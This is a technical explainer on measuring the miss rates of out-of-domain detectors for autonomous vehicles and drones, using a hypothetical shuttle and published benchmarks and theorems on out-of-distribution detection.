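A test set for the shuttle might include photographs of kitchens and galaxies, which are outside its domain but could not occur in use. If the detector rejects them all and they make up half the samples, the measured miss rate falls from 10.3% to 5.2%. But it can be hard to tell which inputs could not occur, because a broken sensor may produce data that look absurd. The causes of unfamiliar data that Hodge and colleagues list include blurred camera images, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, and software that assumes Celsius when the system uses Fahrenheit.

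The test data in the worked example contain outside states in the wrong proportions, except for roadworks, which are missing altogether. Hodge and colleagues attribute such bias to data that are too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. The developers probably had little of the same data for training and tuning, so the detector may well perform worst on the kinds of state that the test under-represents. If so, the test will tend to understate the miss rate.

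A list of outside states can leave out kinds that occur in use, because public roads keep changing. The shuttle's list, for example, has no entry for a flooded street. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) describes settings in which new characteristics and interactions appear suddenly, and concludes that nobody can validate a system once and for all in such settings. If unlisted kinds make up 2% of outside time, they can raise the miss rate by up to about two percentage points.

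Statisticians can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the unlisted share from records of real operation. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a log of 50 independent outside episodes includes three kinds that occurred only once, an estimated 6% of future episodes will be of kinds not yet in the log. The estimate is rough and assumes that the future resembles the logged period.

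### Why the outside is harder to sample than the inside

The operator can sample states inside the operational design domain by running the shuttle normally and recording what happens. The recordings will contain rain, sun, cyclists and parked vans in roughly the proportions of ordinary service.

States outside the domain have no such convenient source. The approval describes the domain, and, as Hodge and colleagues note, people define what falls outside it only by implication. The approval doesn't give the relative frequencies of outside states or even divide them into kinds. One careful team could make fog 40% of its test set and another could make it 10%, without either contradicting the definition of the domain.

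Waiting for outside states to occur is slow. If the shuttle's 90 outside minutes a year come in ten-minute episodes, it has nine episodes a year. At one sample per episode, it would take 333 years to collect the 2,995 independent samples needed to show a miss rate below 0.1%, assuming no misses. A hundred shuttles could do it in a little over three years, but the town's roadworks would continue during that time.

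### What theory rules out

Inside data alone can't guarantee a low miss rate without some further assumption. Several theoretical results show which assumptions are enough and which aren't.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any detector that scores one input at a time, there is some other distribution of inputs on which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector has perfect knowledge of the distribution of familiar inputs. They assume only that, with some probability, different inputs share the same score.

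For example, suppose a camera inside the domain produces only four images, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the detector scores A and B at 10 and C and D at 90. Suppose also that an outside distribution produces only A and C, half the time each. Half the scores are still 10 and half 90, so at any threshold the detector rejects the same share of outside images as of inside ones. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss 99% of outside images from a distribution built this way.

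The proof covers only decisions based on a single input. A detector that used a minute of inputs could detect that B and D had stopped appearing.

Zhang and colleagues also show that no method can be perfect if some inputs can come from both the inside and outside distributions. They doubt that this overlap explains the failures on standard image benchmarks, because nobody would expect a collection of animal and vehicle images to include a picture of a house number. They attribute the failures to poorly estimated probabilities instead. But overlap is a practical problem for an out-of-domain detector. If unmapped roadworks produce the same images as mapped ones, in the same proportions, a camera-only detector that misses 60% of the unmapped ones must also reject 40% of the mapped ones.

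In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from unlimited familiar data. They consider a set of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of familiar inputs with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. The algorithm sees samples from the familiar distribution only. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of samples grows, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every situation in the set.

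If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of detectors. One reason is that where the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the detector should accept an input if unfamiliar ones are rare and reject it if they are frequent. The detector can't learn that frequency from familiar data alone.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, standard neural networks can learn the task in every situation if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, calculate that there are more than 10^6,000,000 possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. The guarantee also concerns ever-larger samples, so it doesn't show that a practical number is enough. *On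 the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of the 2022 paper, adds similar impossibility results for AUROC.

In a later reply, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. They let the number of samples depend on the situation, so that the algorithm keeps collecting data until it has enough. Some impossible cases then become possible:

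| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Can an algorithm learn from familiar samples alone? |
|---|---|
| They don't overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes, and a fixed number of samples is enough if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes, with the same condition for a fixed number |
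| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes | Not in general, for inputs with two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes, but no fixed number of samples is enough for every situation |

When a gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within the gap's width of a familiar sample. No unfamiliar input can be that close, so the detector never misses one. Its false alarms become rarer as familiar samples accumulate.

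That would guarantee a miss rate of zero without any outside data. The shuttle has no such gap, because its domain ends at a visibility of 100 metres, and fog with a visibility of 99 metres looks almost exactly like fog with a visibility of 101. Any limit on a continuous quantity, such as light, rainfall or speed, creates the same problem.

These theorems concern learning a detector without outside data. They don't stop testers from measuring a finished detector on outside data.

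### Do only plausible outside states matter?

An engineer might object that the proofs depend on unrealistic cases. No town has weather in which the camera would record only images A and C. A detector's failure on a state the shuttle will never meet harms nobody, so the tests need to cover only plausible states.

The objection is right about absurd states, and the weighted sum already gives them no weight. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers must specify which unfamiliar distributions matter. Fang and colleagues show that, with a finite number of possible familiar distributions and a bounded range of inputs, learning is possible exactly when one detector can come close to the best result on a familiar distribution and on every unfamiliar one that might accompany it. Restricting the unfamiliar distributions makes that condition easier to meet.

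A list of the plausible kinds of outside state is useful even without their proportions. If the four kinds on the shuttle's list are the only ones, its miss rate can't exceed 60%, the rate for roadworks, the worst kind. If the operator can also show that roadworks never take up more than 20% of outside time, the worst possible mix is 20% roadworks and 80% darkness, which gives a miss rate of 16%. Rough knowledge of the operation can therefore bound the miss rate, though less tightly than the exact mix would.

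The objection lets testers ignore absurd states, but they still have to list the ordinary ones, which was always the harder part. They may overlook even a plausible state. Everyone knows that towns have roadworks, yet the shuttle's testers had no footage of them. The 60% limit depends on having measured the miss rate for roadworks, and both limits depend on the list being complete.

### The case against image test sets

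Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets can't support strong claims about error rates in most domains. Their argument comes from the theory of survey sampling. Suppose there are *N* images that a model could meet, and testers use *n* of them. For a large population, the typical error in the measured accuracy is about

|*ρ*| × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across images, and *ρ* is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. Random selection keeps *ρ* close to zero. With any other selection, *ρ* is unknown, and testers can't estimate it from the test set because they don't know how the model does on the images they left out.

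In the shuttle example, even a small correlation causes a large error. At ten frames a second, the shuttle's outside time over ten years comes to 540,000 frames. If the testers choose 3,000 of them in the proportions 60/30/10/0, a correlation of only 0.023 in size accounts for the whole gap between 0.92% and 10.3%. Ten frames chosen at random would typically give an error of about the same size. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a similar result, in which a non-random survey of 250,000 people was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

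Some of their conclusions go too far. They calculate that, with a correlation of 0.1, testers would need half of all possible images to be confident of an error within five percentage points. But by their own limit on *ρ*, a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least about 1% of the population. In a population of 10²⁰ images, no real test set comes near that, so its correlation must be far smaller. The calculation therefore doesn't show that every small test set is inaccurate. The argument does show that a non-random test set isn't guaranteed to be accurate, and that making it bigger doesn't change this.

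Reweighting is the usual remedy in surveys. Goldman and Tsotsos object that it requires reliable outside information, such as a census, and that no census of images exists. It also can't remove bias within a group, and it requires every member of the population to have some chance of selection, which the shuttle's roadworks didn't have. The last two objections apply fully to the shuttle, but the first is weaker because the operator can work out the shares of fog, snow, darkness and roadworks from weather stations, sunset times and the council's roadworks permits.

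Using an OOD detector to screen out images that a model can't handle doesn't remove the need for representative test data, because someone must then show how often the detector fails. Researchers measure that with test sets too, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out. They would rather assess how a model reaches its decisions than rely on accuracy figures. Such an assessment is feasible for a light sensor with a fixed limit, but much harder for a neural network.

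They allow that random samples are sometimes possible. A hospital can keep every X-ray it takes for a year and treat the collection as a random sample of its future X-rays, provided its X-rays don't change much from year to year. A second hospital using the same collection must also assume that its X-rays are like the first one's. The shuttle's operator could likewise record every minute the shuttle spends outside its domain for a year, but would need some way to recognise those minutes other than the detector under test. If the detector triggers the recording, the collection will leave out every state it missed.

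## What experiments show when the outside test set changes

The shuttle's miss rates, from 0.2% for fog to 60% for roadworks, are invented. But researchers have found differences just as large when they kept a detector fixed and changed the outside data. Most of these experiments use OOD detectors attached to image classifiers, and the outliers (the images the detector should reject) usually come from other image collections. The results therefore show how much a measurement depends on the test set, but they don't measure how often a deployed detector would miss an outside state.

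### Tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another

Early tests of OOD detectors often used only two image collections, one familiar and one of outliers. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tuned each detector to separate the familiar collection from one set of outliers, then tested it on a third collection containing different outliers. For example, a detector might learn to tell handwritten digits from pictures of clothing and then have to reject pictures of letters. They used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, and averaged each method's accuracy over 308 combinations of three datasets.

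The most direct method was to train a neural network to tell familiar images from outliers. The network was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same collection as its training outliers. When they came from a new collection, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Half the images in each test were outliers, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate added up to 64%. Misses probably made up most of that, because only the outliers had changed.

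The methods with the most freedom to adapt to the first set of outliers tended to lose the most accuracy on the next set. A detector with a single adjustable threshold can learn little that is specific to one set. ODIN, which is nearly that simple, did best on the larger and more varied photographs, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

If the shuttle's developers trained a detector on fog and snow and tested it on new footage of fog and snow, they would be repeating the two-collection test. A high score would not show how well the detector recognises roadworks. Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest variety of outliers available and choosing a method unlikely to overfit to them. Their own outliers were digits, letters, clothing, small photographs and noise, which don't correspond to the outside of any stated ODD.

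### Near and far outliers

Later benchmarks sort outliers by how closely they resemble the familiar images. In *OpenOOD*, near outliers differ from familiar images only in subject, while far outliers also differ visibly in style. When the familiar images are CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, the near outliers are small photographs of other things, and the far outliers include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.

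*OpenOOD v1.5* covers about 40 methods. The table shows the AUROC of five of them when the familiar data are ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. All five use the same trained network, a ResNet-50, and differ only in how they turn its output into a score.

| Detector | AUROC, near outliers | AUROC, far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (MSP) | 76.02% | 85.23% |
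| The same after rescaling (TempScale) | 77.14% | 87.56% |
| Distance to nearest training images (KNN) | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |

MSP scores about five points higher than KNN on near outliers and about five points lower on far ones, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different detector depending on which outliers were used in the test. ASH scores highest in both columns here, but with CIFAR-10 and a smaller network its AUROC on near outliers was 75.27%, well below MSP's 88.03%.

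The changes in ranking are more informative than the gap between the two columns. ImageNet's categories are so varied that the researchers couldn't sort its outliers by content, so they grouped them by how badly detectors did on them. They did sort the smaller collections' outliers by content, and the near outliers weren't always harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR, MSP reached 80.27% on near outliers and 77.76% on far ones. Testers who collect the outside states that look most like inside ones may therefore still miss the hardest cases.

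The researchers also left out two popular outlier sets because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. The shuttle's testers would have a similar problem if all their fog footage came from another vehicle's camera, because a detector could reject the footage based only on how that camera's images look. The benchmark has no ODD either, and its outliers are images from categories that the classifier doesn't know.

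### Familiar objects in the outlier sets

Some outlier sets contain many images that aren't outliers. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of 12 outlier sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as inside if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 categories, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Inside images | Outlier set | Inside images |
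|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Species | 57.0% | Textures | 25.6% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Textures43 | 20.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. The rest is accidental, such as a zebra in a picture that illustrates stripes.

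When a detector correctly accepts the hay, the test counts it as a miss. On Species, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would appear to miss about 54% of the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the inside images from four of the sets and measured the miss rate again, using a vision transformer, a type of neural network, as the classifier. In some cases it fell by more than half. On Species, it fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 points for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

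In all four sets, the Mahalanobis detector improved more than MSP after the cleaning, so the inside images had made the difference between the two look smaller. Inside images can also make the worse detector score higher. One shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and ImageNet has a category for poles. The vision transformer recognises the pole, so MSP accepts the image and the test counts a miss, whereas the weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing, so MSP rejects the image and the test counts a success.

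With enough such images, the ranking reverses. Suppose detector A misses 10% of true outliers and accepts 95% of images with a familiar object in the background, while detector B misses 30% of true outliers and accepts only half of the images with a familiar object. If 57% of the test images contain a familiar object, A will appear to miss 58% of the outliers and B only 41%. (These figures are invented. The comparison between MSP and the Mahalanobis detector showed a wider gap after cleaning, not a new order.)

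Mislabeled images also affect the near-outlier results in *OpenOOD v1.5*, because SSB-hard is one of its two near-outlier sets. If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images are actually in-distribution, a perfect detector that scores them like other in-distribution images will have an AUROC of only about 79% on that set. Some of the apparent difficulty of near outliers may therefore come from wrong labels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build an outlier set that is both clean and challenging without checking the images by hand. An automatic filter would itself have to be a strong detector, which is the kind of system the set is supposed to test. The shuttle's testers could also let in-domain data into their outlier set by labelling whole recordings. A drive labelled "fog" may include several minutes with visibility above 100 metres, which the detector would be right to accept.

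### Averages that hide the worst cases

The same team then built its own outlier set, NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 categories. With the labels clean, the differences between categories remained enormous. The detector with the lowest average miss rate, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, missed these shares at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

| Outlier category | Missed | ImageNet category the network confuses it with |
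|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

A vision transformer trained on a larger set of categories recognised 92% of the fur seals, so the images contained the information needed to identify them. This differs from the shuttle example, where the same image could show either mapped or unmapped roadworks.

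NINCO's average miss rate gives each of the 64 categories equal weight. Bitterwolf and colleagues aimed for variety and difficulty when choosing the categories because, they say, there is no way to draw a random sample of everything a classifier might meet. The average is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't estimate a miss rate in any real operation, and NINCO's categories don't come from an ODD. The team recommends publishing the result for every category so that readers can look up the ones that matter to them.

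They also ran 17 simple tests with artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A ConvNext network with the Mahalanobis distance, which had one of the better averages on NINCO, missed every black, white and grey image. The shuttle's camera might produce such images if something covered the lens. Averaging these results with those from thousands of photographs would hide the problem, so the team suggests counting any test with a miss rate above 10% as a failure and reporting the number of failures separately.

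### Faults in a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) is a benchmark that uses a simulated lunar lander instead of photographs. The lander's controller had learned to land by trial and error. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Every fault began at step 166 of a flight of up to 500 steps, which left at most 334 steps to detect it.

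The detector with the best average AUROC predicts the lander's next state from its current state and the controller's action, and uses the prediction error as its score. Its results on four of the faults were:

| Fault | AUROC | False-alarm rate when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lander's movements are larger or smaller than normal | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
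| The same change, introduced gradually | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
| The position readings are out of date | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| The main engine has an abnormal effect | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 |

Across all nine faults, the false-alarm rate in the third column ranged from 0.8% to 87.6%. This rate is calculated with a different threshold for each fault, so it shows how well the scores separate faulty from normal data but not how the detector would perform in use. The last column uses a single threshold, the highest score from a set of normal flights. The researchers recorded 334 steps for any flight in which the alarm never sounded, so the engine fault's value of 334 means the detector never detected it.

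Even for the fault it separated best in this table, the detector raised no alarm for an average of 89% of the available time. Another detector, based on statistics of recent readings, had a slightly lower AUROC for that fault, 0.899, but raised an alarm after 27 steps.

The strength of a fault mattered as much as its type. Mittag and colleagues repeated the change to the lander's movements at five strengths. At the weakest, the AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608 and the false-alarm rate in the third column rose from 17.0% to 69.5%. The result on a test set that contains "altered movement" therefore depends heavily on how much alteration the testers choose, and the same would be true of fog in the shuttle's tests.

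The timing of test data can also inflate a detector's AUROC. One detector in the experiment, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 at first. But its output also rises during normal flights, and all the faults occur late in the flight. When the researchers compared faulty steps with normal steps from the same point in the flight, the AUROC fell to 0.539, little better than guessing. Similarly, if all the shuttle's fog footage dates from November and all its clear footage from June, a detector could appear to recognise fog when it is responding to the low sun.

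The lander is closer to a vehicle than a photograph collection is, but its outside states are faults that the researchers injected to make conditions differ from training, not violations of a stated ODD. A severe fault would probably be outside any sensible ODD, but a very weak one might well be inside. The researchers also present the experiment as a demonstration in a single simulated environment, not as a comprehensive comparison.

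### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that even a clean and varied outlier set tests the wrong thing, because a monitor should reject inputs on which the model is wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. They built 27 outlier sets around three familiar image collections. A third of the sets contained unfamiliar categories, a third contained familiar images that the team had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and the rest contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to mislead a network.

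They then measured how many wrong predictions a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they simulated by rejecting every image they knew to be an outlier. With unfamiliar categories, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors made by two types of network. The remaining errors were on familiar images, which the detector accepted. On the altered and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

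The 93% figure depends on the mix of test images. When half the images are outliers from unknown categories, half the predictions are certain to be wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches all of them. Suppose the shuttle's recogniser were wrong on every input from outside the ODD and on 2% of inputs from inside it. With only 0.05% of its running time outside the ODD, a perfect out-of-domain detector would catch 2.4% of the errors. This supports the argument that detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot replace detecting errors.

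The comparison between six real monitors also changed with the target. Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching wrong predictions but not at catching outliers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD results don't reliably predict which monitor will catch the most errors. None of their 27 sets comes from an ODD.

Part of their objection is that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. They took photographs that a network classified with 93.7% accuracy and brightened them in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The training data don't determine at which step the pictures become outliers, so somebody has to decide. But it is easy to check whether a prediction is wrong when the test images have labels.

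### Risk and coverage

Carmakers also need a way to relate a detector's results to safety requirements. Existing standards offer little help, according to Henriksson (2023) in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, lists 75 techniques for reducing risk in software. For the most serious hazards, about two-thirds of the techniques either don't apply to machine learning or would need adapting.

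His framework plots risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. Lowering the threshold rejects more inputs, which reduces coverage and, if the detector works, risk. A safety engineer can set a maximum risk and read off the curve how much of the time the system would remain available.

Henriksson began with small images, using Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Tiny ImageNet is another general image collection, unrelated to an ODD. He later applied the curve to public driving datasets, which are much closer to the shuttle's problem. But the curve still scores the detector by the model's errors, so it doesn't require a stated ODD or measure how well a detector enforces one. He also found that detectors performed differently depending on how far the underlying network's training had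 progressed.

The curve also depends on how much outside data the test contains. Suppose a model errs on 2% of inside inputs and 50% of outside ones, and its detector accepts 99% of inside inputs and misses 10% of outside ones. If half the test inputs are outside, the risk is 6.4% at a coverage of 54.5%. In the shuttle's real operation, the risk would be 2.00% at a coverage of about 99%. If the detector missed every outside input, the risk in operation would rise only to 2.02%, so a safety engineer looking at that curve could easily overlook the failure.

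### Scoring a detector against the ODD

An out-of-domain detector is meant to flag states outside the operational design domain (ODD), even when the prediction is correct. Catching wrong predictions is a separate, also sensible, goal for a monitor. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims about an autonomous system hold only for its ODD. If the ODD excludes fog, a correct prediction in fog doesn't extend those claims to fog.

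On the brightened photographs, detecting model errors and detecting out-of-domain images can require very different decisions. Suppose an ODD excludes the first level of extra brightness, at which the network still classifies 80.4% of the images correctly. A perfect error monitor would accept all the correctly classified images, so its miss rate as an out-of-domain detector would be 80.4%. If a perfect out-of-domain detector were tested against model errors, 80.4% of its rejections would count as mistakes, because it would reject every image.

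Stopping the system outside its ODD can be useful even when the model's output is correct, because the model is only one part of the system. The shuttle's camera might detect every pedestrian on a snowy street while the shuttle still takes too long to stop. The set of inputs that the model gets right also changes whenever the developers retrain it, while the ODD stays the same until someone revises it. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin and Delmas, use one monitor for the ODD and another for signs of model error.

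Benchmark labels can even be the opposite of what an ODD requires. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes an extended test in which blurred or otherwise altered pictures of known categories count as familiar, because they still show those categories. Some of these pictures come from ImageNet-C, whose alterations include artificial fog. Rejecting fog therefore lowers a detector's score on this test, but the shuttle's detector must reject fog.

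The landing images of Dario and colleagues come closest to what a test against an ODD needs, because the ODD is explicit, although the team scored its monitors by the runway detector's errors. The ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft within set limits of position and attitude, and clear daylight without bad weather. The team made 15 altered copies of each of its 2,212 test images, using five kinds of alteration at three strengths each. The fog copies are clearly outside this ODD. The blurred and noisy copies are harder to classify, because the ODD has no condition about camera image quality. For the brightened copies, somebody would first have to decide how bright "clear daylight" can be.

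The 33,180 altered copies all derive from the same 79 runways, so they contain far fewer than 33,180 independent samples. When the team divided its training data, it kept all the images of a runway together because they were too similar to put in different subsets.

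## Where data on outside states come from

Dario and colleagues obtained outside data by adding fog to existing pictures. Testers can also cross the domain's limits on purpose, act out scenarios that experts have listed, record ordinary use or run simulations. These methods differ in how testers know that a sample is from outside the domain. Each also produces a different mix of outside states, which may not resemble the mix that occurs in operation.

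### Crossing the limits on purpose

If a limit is a number, testers can exceed it and use the measured value to label the data. Testers can break the shuttle's four limits in 15 ways: four single violations, six pairs, four triples and all four at once.

Torens and colleagues ran a test of this kind at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with the camera drone that looked for mannequins. They distinguished the conditions in which the aircraft could fly from the narrower ones for which they had designed the person detector. In daylight and good weather, the aircraft could fly at heights of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The detector's limits were heights of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of 10 metres per second and a tilt of 10 degrees. The team set these limits using the available training data and engineering judgment.

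Their monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite-derived altitude. It checked position against four overlapping virtual fences and a corridor around the planned route.

In October 2022 the team flew the same route 12 times and recorded 6,993 images:

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | None |
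| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | None |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Speed |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Altitude |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Vertical | Altitude |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward, then backward | Camera angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Vertical | Altitude and speed |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Vertical, with tape on the lens | None |

The person detector missed more mannequins when the sample included images from outside the domain, and a larger share of its reports were false. Inside the domain, 96% of the objects it reported were real mannequins, compared with 74% over all the flights. The team didn't publish a miss rate for the monitor itself, so the flights show that the limits are worth enforcing but not how reliably the monitor enforces them.

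To measure a miss rate from such flights, a team would have to plan them differently. Only flight 11 broke two limits at once, so the flights covered one of the eight possible pairs of violations (the drone can be too low or too high, too fast, and tilted forward or backward). Every violation was also large. The smallest was an altitude of 15 metres against a minimum of 20, but an altitude check is most likely to fail at 19 or 51 metres, where a small error in the terrain map is enough to change the result. The team also did not fly at night or in bad weather.

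Labels can mislead even when the limits are numbers. Labelling a whole flight at 80 metres as outside the domain mislabels some of the data, as it does with whole drives, because the aircraft passes through the permitted altitudes on its way up and down. If testers take the label from the same altitude reading that the monitor uses, the two will always agree, and the measured miss rate will be zero even if the reading is wrong by 10 metres. Taking the label from a second instrument avoids this.

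The test plan determines the mix of states in the data. Half of the DLR flights broke a limit, which is reasonable for a week of testing but unrelated to how often an air taxi would break one. Combinations of conditions have the same problem. Snow and darkness often occur together in winter, while fog and new roadworks coincide only by chance, so a plan that gives all 15 of the shuttle's combinations equal weight will distort the miss rate.

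### Lists of hazardous scenarios

Some outside states are too complicated to describe as a number over a limit. To find them, Hawkins and colleagues have developers describe the important features of the environment outside the domain, perhaps in a table beside the corresponding features inside it. People who know that environment then work out which scenarios could be hazardous, using an established method such as Hazop. In a Hazop study, a team applies guide words such as "less" or "late" to each part of a system. For the shuttle, applying "less" to visibility gives fog, and applying "late" to the map gives roadworks that aren't on it yet.

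This can reveal states that nobody would find by varying the weather. One of their examples is a car that can drive itself only on motorways. After an accident, lane closures divert it onto a minor road, where each image looks normal. Another is a drone that a storm blows out to sea, where it loses contact with its base and should not treat the water as a landing site.

The experts first decide which scenarios are outside the domain, and somebody must then film or simulate them. Their list will be incomplete because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, people can analyse only the features they can imagine. It will also favour dangerous scenarios over frequent ones. A panel discussing the shuttle would probably think of a lorry sliding on snow before a late-running service that finishes ten minutes after sunset, yet late running may account for far more of the time the shuttle spends outside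 its domain.

Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence about four situations: approaching the domain's boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. Still photographs of thick fog show none of these, so even a large collection can't be used to measure how long the detector takes to notice gradually thickening fog.

### Recordings from ordinary use

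An operator can also record real exits from the domain as they happen. These recordings are realistic, but if the detector triggers them, the log leaves out the exits it missed. Logging handovers to a human driver adds the missed exits that the driver caught, but not those that neither noticed. A driver who takes over as soon as fog appears also cuts the recording short, so the log contains plenty of thin fog but little of the thicker fog that follows. Weather-station readings and roadworks permits can help testers find and label exits afterwards.

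Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose to start recording before anyone restricts the vehicle to a domain. Their proposal begins with a definition of what the detector has to achieve. Let *D* be the domain that people have specified and *A* the set of states that the detector accepts. The first requirement is

*A* ⊆ *D*

Everything the detector accepts must lie within the specified domain. If the domain excludes snow, the detector must not accept any snowy state. Strictly speaking, this requires a miss rate of zero. A detector could achieve that by rejecting everything, so a useful one also needs a limit on false alarms.

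A separate requirement for the neural network that the detector protects is that *A* must also lie within *C*, the set of states in which the network is certain of its prediction. The network's error rate must stay below a fixed limit when it is certain, and Cheng and colleagues count its output as correct when it is uncertain and reports this. The two requirements don't restrict how *D* and *C* relate to each other, so testers can check each requirement independently. Because networks can be overconfident, the researchers suggest judging certainty from outside the network, by checking its predictions on many slightly altered copies of an input.

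Formal proof of either requirement is difficult, so the researchers use statistical tests, which need a population to sample from. They suggest using all the data that a fleet of vehicles with the same sensor configuration records over a long period, such as a year. To capture natural states outside the domain, the manufacturer first sells the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners may use in all reasonable situations. Later it upgrades the feature to automated driving and restricts the domain. The earlier recordings will then include driving in snow, in fog and at night, conditions in which the automated version must not operate.

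One accepted snowy state refutes *A* ⊆ *D*. A test in which the detector rejects every outside state cannot confirm it, however many states the test includes. Such a test gives at most an upper bound on the miss rate, and that bound applies to the outside states that the fleet met.

Cheng and colleagues don't compare the fleet's mix of outside states with the later system's, but there is good reason to expect them to differ. The shuttle stops at sunset, so its only darkness is a few minutes of dusk when it runs late, while residents may drive home at midnight. Suppose that residents' cars carry the shuttle's cameras for a year, and that 70% of their time outside the domain is in darkness, 15% in fog, 10% in snow and 5% among unmapped roadworks. For simplicity, assume that all of the fleet's darkness is deep night, of which the detector misses 0.5%, compared with 5% of dusk. The fleet's data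 then give a miss rate of 3.5%, about a third of the shuttle's true 10.3%.

The testers can easily close most of that gap by weighting the fleet's results by the shuttle's own mix. This raises the estimate to 9.4%, because the fleet did record some roadworks. The remaining difference comes from dusk, which weighting cannot recover from pictures taken at midnight. A real fleet would also record some dusk. The testers could select the first few minutes after each crossing of a limit, because these are more like the shuttle's exits than a journey that began in the dark.

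Other differences are harder to correct. Human drivers turn round when they see a flooded street, so the fleet's recordings will include little footage of driving through one, but a driverless vehicle that doesn't recognise the flood may keep going. If the upgrade to automated driving includes a new camera, the old recordings won't match the configuration of the system under test. Even so, a fleet is the most promising of these sources for estimating a miss rate, because it can supply both natural images and some evidence of how often each state occurs.

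### Simulated states and altered images

In a simulator, the testers choose the visibility, so they know exactly whether a scene lies outside the domain. They can also create rare scenes cheaply and dangerous ones without hurting anybody. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that every simulation is a model, and that justifying that it represents the real world can be hard. Engineers can make the data more realistic by connecting real components to the simulation, but the programmer still chooses the proportions of fog, snow and darkness, and a detector may react to the look of the graphics instead of the weather.

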